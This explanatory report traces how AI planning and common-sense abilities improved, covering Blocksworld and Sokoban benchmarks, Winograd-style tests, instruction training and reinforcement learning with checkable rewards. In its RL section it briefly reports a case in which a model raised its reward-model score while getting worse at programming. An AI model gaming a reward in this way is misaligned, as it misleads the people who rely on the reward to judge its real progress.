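Corrêa and colleagues describe the rise from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 as "a dramatic leap" and attribute it to GPT-5's training for reasoning. The description fits if only the three OpenAI models in the test are considered. The score rose by 20 tasks in the 15 months between the tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, then by 185 in the next four months. That put GPT-5 about 11 years ahead of the earlier rate of progress, a large enough discontinuity to count as substantial by AI Impacts' standard.

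But R1 came out three months before GPT-4.1 and scored nearly eight times as high, so GPT-4.1 was never the best model. (The researchers accessed R1 under a name with no date, so they may have tested a later version, but o1-preview had already shown in 2024 what reasoning models could do.) GPT-4.1 was newer than R1 but wasn't a reasoning model. GPT-5 solved 44 more tasks than the best earlier model.

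In this test, the leap is between models with and without reasoning training, and it came before GPT-5. Among reasoning models, progress looks gradual. The best score on obfuscated tasks rose from 93 to 231 in 13 months, and no new model raised it by more than 51. The test can't show how suddenly the first reasoning models improved on their predecessors, because it includes neither o1 nor any other model from the two years between GPT-3.5's first release and R1.

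The test may also make the leap look bigger than it was. Its smallest Blocksworld tasks have five blocks, as many as the largest in PlanBench's main set. A model that could solve only small puzzles would therefore score close to zero. Several models without reasoning training solved more than half of PlanBench's ordinary puzzles, so they had some ability.

Obfuscated tasks are a harder case, because those models scored below 5% even on PlanBench's small puzzles. However, scores were higher on an easier test. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave 40 Blocksworld puzzles to Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model without reasoning training. They replaced a growing share of the names with meaningless ones, which left the shortest plan for each puzzle unchanged. The model solved 67.5% of the puzzles with ordinary names, 47.5% when half the names were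 meaningless and 40% when all were.

These puzzles were very easy. The researchers drew them from a set of 126 in which the typical shortest plan has four steps and 15 puzzles start with the goal already true. Still, the result suggests that scores near zero on Mystery Blocksworld hid some ability to plan with unfamiliar names. It also shows that a good part of the model's success depended on the names, because only the names changed.

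The first reasoning models fit neither Christiano's view nor Yudkowsky's perfectly. o1-preview was far ahead of earlier models on disguised puzzles from the start, as Yudkowsky would expect of a new method. But a rival, DeepSeek, had a strong reasoning model within four months, which looks more like the competitive industry Christiano expects. The practical effect was also small at first, because o1-preview cost about 65 times as much as GPT-4o, and Fast Downward could already solve the same puzzles almost for free.

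Better prompts did not have the same effect. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared six ways of prompting four models that had no reasoning training. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or an explicit plan raised success by up to 20 points for three of the four models, but none of the gains was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The more elaborate methods used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct request, with no clear benefit.

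### Shortest plans

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could find the shortest plan in Blocksworld, not just a valid one. In each puzzle, the model had to remove target blocks from towers, then stack them in a given order.

The researchers chose most of the puzzles so that a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

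shortest plan = 2 × (blocks on top of the targets) + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

Each block in the way takes two steps, one to lift it off and one to put it on the table. Each target except the lowest then takes two more, to pick it up and stack it. In the easiest puzzle of one set, seven blocks cover one target and three cover the other. The model found the shortest plan, which has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 steps.

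The paper claims that language models track the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision". Its appendix reports much more mixed results:

| What grows from puzzle to puzzle | Puzzles | Valid plans | Shortest plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the towers, with one target | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| Number of towers, with one target in each | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| Number of towers, with two targets in each | 50 | 18 | 5 |
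| Towers, height and targets together | 33 | 16 | 16 |

Overall, Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plan for 43 of 174 puzzles, or 25%. The paper's claim holds for two of the four sets if you count only the puzzles the model solved. The main text also gives a success rate of about 58% for the two sets in which the number of towers grows, while the appendix implies 33% and 36%.

The comparison with classical planners is also weak. Bohnet and colleagues report that the planners hit a "hard wall" on all but the easiest puzzles, but they allowed only 60 seconds per puzzle. In the set with one target per tower, the planner LAMA failed on every puzzle with more than 24 towers. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, where it had 30 minutes, LAMA solved 28 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks. Also, a few lines of code could solve any puzzle that fits the formula, by clearing the blocks above each target and then stacking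 the targets. Gemini 3 Pro did well to find and follow this method, but the result doesn't show that it can search through many possible plans better than a program built for searching.

With two targets in each tower, the recipe no longer gives the shortest plan, because moving a target straight to its final place while digging for another sometimes takes fewer moves. Here most of the model's valid plans were about 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

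The drop in performance looks sharper than independent errors would produce. In the set where everything grows together, the model solved all 15 puzzles with shortest plans of up to 422 steps, but only one of the 18 that needed longer plans. If its errors were independent and it had a 50% chance of solving a 500-step puzzle, it would have had about a 4% chance of solving all of the first 15, and it should have solved about six of the other 18. The pattern is closer to the accuracy cliff that Hou, Zhou and colleagues found in repetitive tasks.

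Yet plan length alone can't explain where performance drops sharply. The researchers also described the same puzzles as changes to an abstract network of points and links, without mentioning blocks. In this form, the model failed several easy puzzles but solved one that needed 1,284 steps. The same model can therefore have very different limits on the same underlying problem, depending on how the problem is described.

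### Failing without a choice to make

Sokoban is normally a hard planning problem because one wrong push can trap a box for good. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) removes that difficulty. Its puzzles have one box in a straight corridor, with the player at one end and the target at the other. The solution is to keep moving in the same direction. The researchers varied the corridor's length from 5 to 100 squares and rotated each puzzle four ways.

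The three reasoning models tested, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B, became much less accurate when the solution had more than about 25 moves. (The description of the set-up names GPT-5, but the results are for GPT-5-mini.) In longer corridors, the models often repeated the same step in their reasoning until they reached the 32,768-token limit.

Monti and colleagues present this as a fundamental limit on planning ahead, but they also think the models mainly miscounted the squares. A straight corridor requires almost no planning, but it consists of long rows of repeated characters, which models often count badly. GPT-5-mini did only slightly better when it could use a classical planner, because it often gave the planner the wrong corridor length.

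Corrêa and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 45 Sokoban tasks with up to 78 boxes, and it solved 15. The model received the tasks as PDDL files, which list every square by name, so it didn't have to count characters. In other tests, too, counting errors could easily be mistaken for planning errors. If a model then learned to count reliably, its planning score might rise suddenly even though its planning had not changed.

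Small models can also do very well if they handle only a little information at once. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, trained small networks from scratch to carry out one step of a planning procedure at a time. A surrounding program stored each network's notes and showed it only the note it needed next. On Blocksworld and a puzzle about sorting pancakes by flipping them, the networks solved more than 99% of new puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, their main errors came from arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers.

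However, the researchers taught these networks the procedure for each puzzle. The result shows that a transformer can follow a known procedure for a long time without a frontier model's scale, but not that it can discover a procedure for a new kind of puzzle.

### One ability or two?

A model's score on complete plans can't show which parts of planning it does badly. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests these parts separately with 1,040 questions, 130 of each of eight types. Some ask which actions the rules currently allow, or what an action would change. Others ask whether a fact could ever become true, or which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan (planning researchers call these landmarks).

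They gave the questions to open models from three families, with up to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered both directly and with written reasoning. Most also answered inside a harness that let them keep notes in files about which states they had explored. The researchers then asked how many underlying abilities would explain the pattern of right and wrong answers.

Their method comes from educational testing. In its simplest form, each model has one ability, θ, each question has one difficulty, *b*, and the chance of a correct answer is:

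*P* = σ(θ − *b*)

The function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. With two abilities that a question requires together, the chances multiply:

*P* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

The two-ability product version fitted best on two standard measures that penalise extra complexity. A version in which strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other did worse. On answers held back from the fitting, the product version predicted 86.1% correctly, a small improvement over the one-ability version's 84.7%.

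Huang and colleagues call the two abilities operational reasoning and structural enumeration. Operational reasoning means judging what the rules allow now and what an action will do. Structural enumeration means working out which states are reachable and what every route to the goal has in common. Bigger models were much better at operational reasoning, with a slope of 4.34 against the logarithm of model size, compared with 0.07 for structural enumeration. Written reasoning also raised operational reasoning by 1.81 and slightly lowered structural enumeration.

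If these results hold for larger models, they are a problem for the view that scale will fix everything. When a task needs both abilities, a model can't succeed more often than it gets the structural enumeration right, however good its operational reasoning becomes. Its scores would rise for a while, then level off. A new method that supplied structural enumeration could then raise them sharply, as the missing-ingredient view predicts.

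To test this, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete, verified list of reachable states, so it didn't have to work them out itself. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 70% on questions about whether a fact could become true, but only from 7% to 10% on questions about which actions could ever become possible, and it didn't rise at all on landmark questions. If lacking this list were the only thing holding the model back, it should have improved much more on all three.

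In another experiment, the model had to write a program that listed the reachable states. It did worse than when it reasoned in writing, mostly because it described the puzzle wrongly in the program or listed the states incorrectly. Whenever the program's list was correct, the model's final answer was too. So part of the apparent weakness in structural enumeration may come from translating the rules into a form that a search can use. GPT-5-mini had similar trouble describing corridors to a planner.

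The flat slope could also partly be a floor effect. Models answered only 3% of the questions about possible actions correctly, so an improvement from very bad to bad might barely change the score.

The larger uncertainty is that Huang and colleagues did not test frontier models, and they acknowledge that different abilities may emerge at larger scales or with other training. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 obfuscated tasks, which suggests that it has either gained some capacity for structural enumeration or can solve such tasks without it. The second is possible because a simple procedure can solve many puzzles when any valid plan counts.

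Puzzles with no solution are a better test, because a model has to establish that no sequence of actions would work. Language models have been bad at this. o1-preview identified only 27% of impossible Blocksworld puzzles, and for another 54% it produced a full plan. The older models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised impossible tasks in under 10% of runs. Corrêa and colleagues gave credit only for valid plans, so their scores don't show whether newer models have improved at this. If the models in their table recognised impossible puzzles more often with each release, that would favour the gradual view. If they stayed near o1-preview's level while their other scores rose, structural enumeration would be a much stronger candidate for a missing ingredient.

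## Did common sense arrive gradually?

Common sense covers everyday physics (a tipped cup spills), other people's intentions (a guest who says the room is cold may want the window closed) and facts too obvious to state (to return a rental car, you have to bring the car). AI systems lacked it for decades, and critics said that more of the same methods would not supply it, much as some now say about long-term planning. Language models have since closed most of the gap on written tests, so common sense offers a nearly complete test of the view that such abilities improve gradually.

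### A test meant to require understanding

The best-known test of common sense is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010. The task is to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", the word "it" means the trophy. If "large" is replaced with "small", "it" means the suitcase.

Each question has a twin like this, so a rule that ignores the changed word, such as choosing the nearest noun, gets exactly one of the pair right. The designers also tried to exclude questions answerable by word association. They rejected a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because it is going "so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. People who were given about half of the standard 273 questions got 92% right.

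*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a history written partly by people who helped create the test, explains why it seemed so demanding. The questions draw on knowledge of space, perception, gratitude and odd behaviour at parties. The designers believed that a program able to use all this knowledge would also know a great deal more.

### From guessing to 90%

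The challenge ran as a contest only once, in 2016. The best of six programs scored 58% on 60 similar pronoun problems. Most of the others relied on knowledge that their developers had written in by hand, and did no better than chance. Kocijan and colleagues list later scores on the standard questions:

| Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules plus a search for relevant facts | 57.1% |
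| 2018 | Early language models | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, a Google language model, with extra training | 75.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, trained on thousands of similar questions | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |

The history describes this as going from random guessing to human performance "in a very short time span". The last rise, in 2019, does look like a step, but a small one by AI Impacts' method. The best score had been rising by roughly 12 points a year, so a 15-point rise equals just over a year of progress, and less after subtracting the months that had passed. Training on similar questions probably explains much of the rise. About six months later, GPT-3 came within two points of the 2019 score without this extra training, though some of the test questions had leaked into its training data. Its developers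 judged that the leak had little effect.

The successful systems acquired common-sense knowledge by learning to predict text, without a component built for it. If common sense had a missing ingredient, it was pre-training on huge amounts of text, a general method that also improved many other abilities.

### Steps or slopes?

Researchers responded with harder tests. WinoGrande has about 44,000 pronoun questions written by crowd workers, and its designers used simple classifiers to remove questions that could be answered from word patterns alone. People scored 94% on it and the first models scored 79%. *HellaSwag* (2019) asks which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday event. It replaced a test called SWAG. People scored 88% on SWAG, and models scored under 60% until BERT reached 86% soon after the test came out.

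The clearest evidence about scale comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3 and tested smaller versions of it on the same questions. PIQA, the last test in this table, tests whether a model can pick which of two methods would achieve a practical goal. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Parameters | Winograd | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
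| 125 million | 66% | 52% | 34% | 65% |
| 1.3 billion | 77% | 59% | 55% | 75% |
| 13 billion | 88% | 68% | 71% | 79% |
| 175 billion | 88% | 70% | 79% | 81% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Scores rise gradually with model size. Each model is roughly ten times the size of the one above it, and the gains are usually largest among the smaller models. WinoGrande comes closest to a threshold, because the smallest model scores barely above chance, but its scores also climb gradually from there.

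On multi-digit addition and multiplication, however, the paper reports "a significant jump" between the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models of the same family. All-or-nothing scoring may explain the difference from common sense, because it makes accuracy rise more steeply with scale on long sums but not on questions that need only a single judgement.

Each common-sense test averages over hundreds or thousands of unrelated facts, so its curve could still hide many small jumps. But the curves rule out a single discovery that brought most of common sense at once, at least across this range of sizes.

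Later progress on WinoGrande was slower and depended on more than size. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a model three times as big as GPT-3 that scored less than three points higher when tested without examples. According to figures collected in *WinoWhat* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 69%, about the same as GPT-3, which has 25 times as many parameters. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 80%. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023, but a model trained specifically on such questions had already reached 91% in 2021.

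### Did the models take shortcuts?

In a 2011 email to one of the test's designers, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of question without making progress on the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues think he was right and report several experiments that support his prediction.

Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that a program could answer 37 of the 273 questions using simple word associations. One question describes a tree that falls through a roof and asks what has to be "repaired". Roofs are repaired more often than trees. But this shortcut can't explain much of the final score. A program that got all 37 right and guessed on the rest would average 57%. To reach 90%, RoBERTa must have answered at least 88% of the other questions correctly.

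In 2021, Elazar and colleagues made a broader criticism, attributing high scores to lenient scoring, leftover clues in the questions, and training data that gave away knowledge and reasoning the test was supposed to measure. When they corrected for these, scores dropped significantly. But they studied models with extra training on pronoun questions, so their result is weaker evidence about general models like GPT-3. Other researchers found that models that chose the correct noun often couldn't pick the right explanation for it.

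The replacements had flaws too. In one WinoGrande question, Justin has bipolar disorder and Robert has anxiety, and the model must say who had terrible nerves. It can again answer by word association, linking "nerves" to "anxiety". *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) points out that a HellaSwag question doesn't test common sense if a model can pick the right ending without reading the beginning. A cleaned version of HellaSwag keeps about 1,500 of some 10,000 questions.

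Repairing common-sense tests has not made them better predictors of how models perform on other tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) evaluated 23 open models on four common-sense tests, repaired versions of all four, and eight other tasks that rely on unstated knowledge. Scores on the common-sense tests were most useful for predicting performance on two of the tasks, one about characters with false beliefs and one about whether a series of physical events makes sense. They predicted performance on sarcasm poorly, and some models with higher scores were worse at working out what a speaker had implied. The repaired tests predicted no better, and one was much worse. Scores on the original WinoGrande had a correlation of 0.88 with scores on the false-belief task, compared with 0.35 for a paraphrased version.

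Gevers and Daelemans also expected tests of social knowledge to best predict performance on social tasks, and tests of physical knowledge to best predict performance on physical ones, but overall they didn't. So "common sense" may be a label for many loosely related abilities, which would help explain why no single discovery produced it. The evidence is limited, because the models had at most 72 billion parameters and some tasks had only a few dozen questions.

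Bad tests can also make models look worse than they are. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines a claim that models understand simple statements less well than people do. It argues that the original comparison overestimated the people and underestimated the models. People and weaker models had particular trouble with the same kind of question.

### Trick questions in 2025 and 2026

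The most useful reply to the shortcut objection is a test where shortcuts lead to wrong answers. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* presents questions about space, time and social situations, many with a misleading detail. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes the test as 213 questions with six options each. GPT-4o mini scored 11%, below the 17% expected from guessing, so the misleading details did lead it to wrong answers.

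The best score on SimpleBench has risen quickly:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 27.5% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | June 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable | 2026 | 81.9% |
| People | | 83.7% |

The human figure comes from nine people who answered only some of the questions, so a gap of two points means very little. Scores rose by 14 points in three months with o1-preview. Reasoning training may not have been necessary for that rise, since a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 41.4% without it the following month.

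Some errors have lasted longer than others. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions in 20 categories, each built around a particular trap. One question asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Walking usually makes sense for such a short distance, but here it leaves the car behind. GPT-4o got every question of this kind wrong. The eight models tested averaged 40% on these questions and 40% on questions about what someone could see from a given position.

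Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 80.3% when it reasoned at length, compared with 39.7% for GPT-4o. It answered 74% of the questions correctly in every run and some others in only some runs. Extra reasoning added just three points and lowered scores in a few categories. Tang thinks the models have learned that a car has to be present to be returned, but fail to use that knowledge when a familiar pattern suggests a different answer.

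These results are rough. The paper has no formal human baseline and only five questions per category. It describes ten runs per question but reports 300 responses per model, and its category scores fit three runs better than ten. With three runs, each category score would rest on 15 answers.

Written tests also don't measure the physical skill of acting in a cluttered room, which is a large part of common sense. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, although self-driving cars are an exception.

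### How far does the case transfer to planning?

Plans depend on common sense. Kocijan and colleagues point out that interpreting a pronoun and planning how to load a van can both require knowing that a large object won't fit into a small container. Answering one Winograd question requires working out which of two stacked sacks has to be moved first, which takes much the same knowledge as solving Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle. If models keep improving at such judgements, their plans should contain fewer impossible steps.

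But common-sense knowledge was not enough for reliable planning. GPT-3 answered 88% of the Winograd questions in 2020. Three years later GPT-4, a much stronger model, solved only 35% of Blocksworld puzzles with at most five blocks.

Part of the reason is probably that common-sense tests usually require one judgement, while errors accumulate over the many judgements in a plan. Performance on long plans could therefore improve much more abruptly with scale, even though common sense improved smoothly.

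Training text also seems to be a better source of common sense than of planning. People rarely write that a car must be present to be returned, but many descriptions of parking, washing and lending cars reflect it. Long plans are recorded less fully. A report on a building project may list what the builders did, but it seldom includes every step, the options they rejected or when they noticed that the schedule wouldn't work. A model that learns by predicting text has fewer complete examples of planning to learn from, so more text of the same kind may help planning less than it helped common sense.

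Test scores from 2024 suggest that the two abilities responded to different kinds of training. Mystery Blocksworld, the version with misleading names, is the planning test here:

| Model | Reasoning model? | SimpleBench | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | No | 23.5% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | No | 27.5% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | No | 23.0% | 4% |
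| o1-mini | Yes | 18.1% | 19% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 41.7% | 53% |

o1-mini had the lowest common-sense score of the five and the second-highest planning score. It was a small model, so it presumably knew less about the world than the others, but it had learned to work through a problem in writing. Five models and two tests can't settle the matter. Still, the pattern suggests that the history of common sense is a better guide to how models will acquire the knowledge that goes into a plan than to how they will learn to put a long plan together.

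## What did instruction training and reinforcement learning add?

Since GPT-3, developers have made two large changes to how they train language models. In 2022 OpenAI described how it had trained a model to follow instructions, and by 2024 it was using reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a program can check. If models had planned poorly because their training lacked something, one of these changes may have supplied it. Instruction training made models far more useful but seems to have done little for their planning. RL improved planning much more, and the gains grew as developers used more computing power for it.

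### Learning to follow requests

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in three steps:

1. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to requests, and GPT-3 trained on these demonstrations. This step used about 13,000 requests.
2. The contractors ranked different answers that the model gave to the same request. OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their preferences, using 33,000 requests.
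3. InstructGPT answered 31,000 requests, the reward model scored its answers, and RL made high-scoring answers more likely.

People can't rate every answer the language model writes during training, so the reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ is the same function that Huang and colleagues used to turn ability into a probability. If A scores 1 point higher than B, that chance is 73%, and if A scores 3 points higher, it is 95%.

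The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3, so in their judgment the new training method improved answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

That doesn't mean the small model could do harder things. When the researchers put examples of good answers in GPT-3's prompt, people preferred the large InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time, down from 85%, so GPT-3 already had some of the ability but needed to be shown what people wanted. RL also lowered scores on several public tests, including the common-sense test HellaSwag, until the researchers mixed ordinary text prediction into the training. InstructGPT therefore came closest to a leap in practical usefulness. GPT-4 also had instruction training, and it still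 failed most small Blocksworld puzzles.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

A model can learn to earn higher scores from a reward model without getting better at the task. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems. In mathematics and programming, developers can avoid this particular problem by checking the answer directly.

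Guo and colleagues did so with a model called R1-Zero. They started from a version of DeepSeek-V3 that had trained only on predicting text, and gave it no demonstrations of reasoning. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded attempts that reached the right answer and used the required format. Training then compared each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

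Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Ignoring format, suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If four of the 16 attempts are right, each of those has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

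The program doesn't check the reasoning. An attempt in which the model makes a mistake, finds it and recovers gets the same reward as one that was right throughout. Habits such as checking and backtracking therefore become more common if they lead to more right answers. Words like "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common during R1-Zero's training. In one example, the model stopped partway through solving an equation and went back to the beginning.

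This should help with planning for two reasons. First, pre-training gives a model little incentive to look ahead, as Hanna and Ameisen pointed out, but under RL the model has to continue from its own words, and a bad first step can lose it the whole reward. Second, the written reasoning gives the model somewhere to record the state after each action, try a different action and compare the results. A program that checks plans in PDDL could supply the reward, though R1-Zero trained on mathematics, programming and logic problems.

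### Eight days of training

R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. The model's answers grew steadily longer, although the training did not reward length. On another set of mathematics problems, accuracy on the easy ones soon levelled off at 90% to 95%, while accuracy on the hardest rose from about 55% to 90%.

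At step 8,200 of 10,400, the engineers doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, which caused both the score and the length of answers to jump. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training and became much more common after about step 8,000. Guo and colleagues think the model learns particular forms of reflection at particular stages. The higher length limit may also have contributed to the more frequent use of "wait", since the two changes came so close together.

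The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, had further training on demonstrations and human preferences. It improved very unevenly on the ordinary instruction-trained version of DeepSeek-V3:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
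| Following detailed instructions (IF-Eval) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

The model improved most on the kinds of problem it was trained on. It also improved on science, so some of the benefit carried over. Software repair, the test most like a long practical task, improved by only seven points. Guo and colleagues had done little RL on it because checking each attempt took too long. If RL had completed a compact core of intelligence like the one Yudkowsky describes, software repair should have improved much more without targeted training.

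R1-Zero's training took about 198 hours on 512 chips. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put this at 3.75% of the computing power DeepSeek had used for pre-training. So an improvement can be gradual when plotted against computing power and still take only about eight days. Outsiders who see only the released model can't tell whether its abilities jumped during training.

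Interconnects' *Crafting a good (reasoning) model* (2025), a talk by the researcher Nathan Lambert, repeats an analyst's claim that OpenAI built o1 on the same base model as GPT-4o. If that is right, later training alone accounts for the large difference between the two models on planning puzzles. OpenAI's charts showed o1's AIME score climbing steadily as the company used more compute for RL and as the model thought for longer.

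### Does RL create ability or draw it out?

A model that succeeds once in 50 attempts already has some ability to solve a problem. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If its chance on each attempt at a problem is *q*, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems. RL raises that chance to 90% on seven of them and lowers it to zero on the other three. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 2% on average and the RL model solves 63%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves over 99% and the RL model 70%. The base model overtakes the RL model at about 60 attempts.

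Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. RL models did better with one attempt, but their base models caught up after tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts. In one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while success within 256 attempts fell. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the RL models could solve.

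Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard questions from one test, each of which it had answered correctly at least once, and found at least one valid solution for 24. Base models also gave high probability to the solutions that RL models wrote, though this check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning did extend the range of problems it could solve.

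Even on this view, RL still has a lot of room to improve models. Yue and colleagues tried six RL methods, and with each one, the trained model's success rate on a single attempt was more than 40 points below the base model's success rate within 256 attempts.

How useful it is to draw out a model's existing ability depends on whether anyone can recognise a right answer. For a PDDL puzzle, a program can check 256 plans and keep one that works. An agent that sends a payment or pours concrete gets one attempt, so raising its chance of success from 2% to 90% could change what people delegate to it.

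For long plans, it becomes hard to distinguish creating an ability from drawing it out. Suppose a task has 20 parts, all of which must go right. A base model with a 50% chance on each part completes the task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises that chance to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. RL has only made the model more reliable at things it could already do, but a test of the whole task would show a new ability.

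### Problems the base model never solved

Later studies challenged the claim that base models set a limit. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles about building programs that sort robots by their coloured tape. The researchers invented the programming notation, so no model could have seen it in training. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles in one family. These 12,800 failures suggest an average success rate below about one in 4,000.

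Ordinary RL with pass-or-fail rewards did not improve the model, because failed attempts all received the same reward, which left nothing to compare. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Partial credit alone soon stopped helping, and the model still solved almost no puzzles completely. When they switched back to pass-or-fail rewards, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

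The model had clearly learned to do something it could not do reliably before. But the result is also compatible with a proof that supports the other side. Davis and Recht showed that a certain family of RL methods can't improve a model that never produces a correct answer, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding partly correct answers. They also tested how well such skills transfer, using problems about simulating bouncing balls. Trained models could handle harder versions and some new combinations of familiar skills, but usually failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

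*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a result closer to planning, in which a model that reads images had to find its way through mazes. The base model solved no mazes that needed at least five steps and two turns, even with up to 512 attempts. After RL, the model could manage about six steps, up from two, and solved roughly 10% of mazes with two turns. RL therefore extended what the model could do, though six steps is still a very short plan.

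Total scores can hide such gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training and finds that some became solvable within 256 attempts, but more became unsolvable, so the total fell. Some of these losses may be avoidable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that raised success both on one attempt and within 256. However, the method included guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the model's limit, so the new ideas may have come from the teacher, as in Yue and colleagues' experiment with a stronger model's reasoning.

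Longer training may also matter. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) finds that when a 7-billion-parameter model was given the largest number of attempts, its success rate fell sharply during the first 160 training steps, then slowly rose. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) explains this as an early period in which training favours solutions the model was already likely to produce, followed by more exploration. But in *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the opposite order for a trillion-parameter model, which first became able to solve a wider range of problems and then became more reliable within that range.

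The two studies differ in model size, methods and training problems, so they don't settle which order is normal. Together with the maze and robot puzzles, they make it look unlikely that RL is strictly limited to abilities the base model already has. But RL still depends heavily on the base model. Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter model learned from fewer examples and reached higher scores than one with 104 billion parameters.

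### What each gain costs

In October 2025, Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of AI agents, compared two ways of improving a reasoning model, spending more compute on RL and letting the finished model think for longer, which uses more inference compute. He found that about 100 times more inference compute often lifts a score from 20% to 80%. On OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times more RL compute lifted the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. OpenAI's results for o1 and its successor o3 roughly agree, rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

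By Ord's estimate, RL compute has to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same gain, so ten times more RL helps about as much as three times more thinking. Ord had also found that most of the first reasoning models' improvement came from using longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one case. On this account, RL's main contribution was to make the extra thinking productive.

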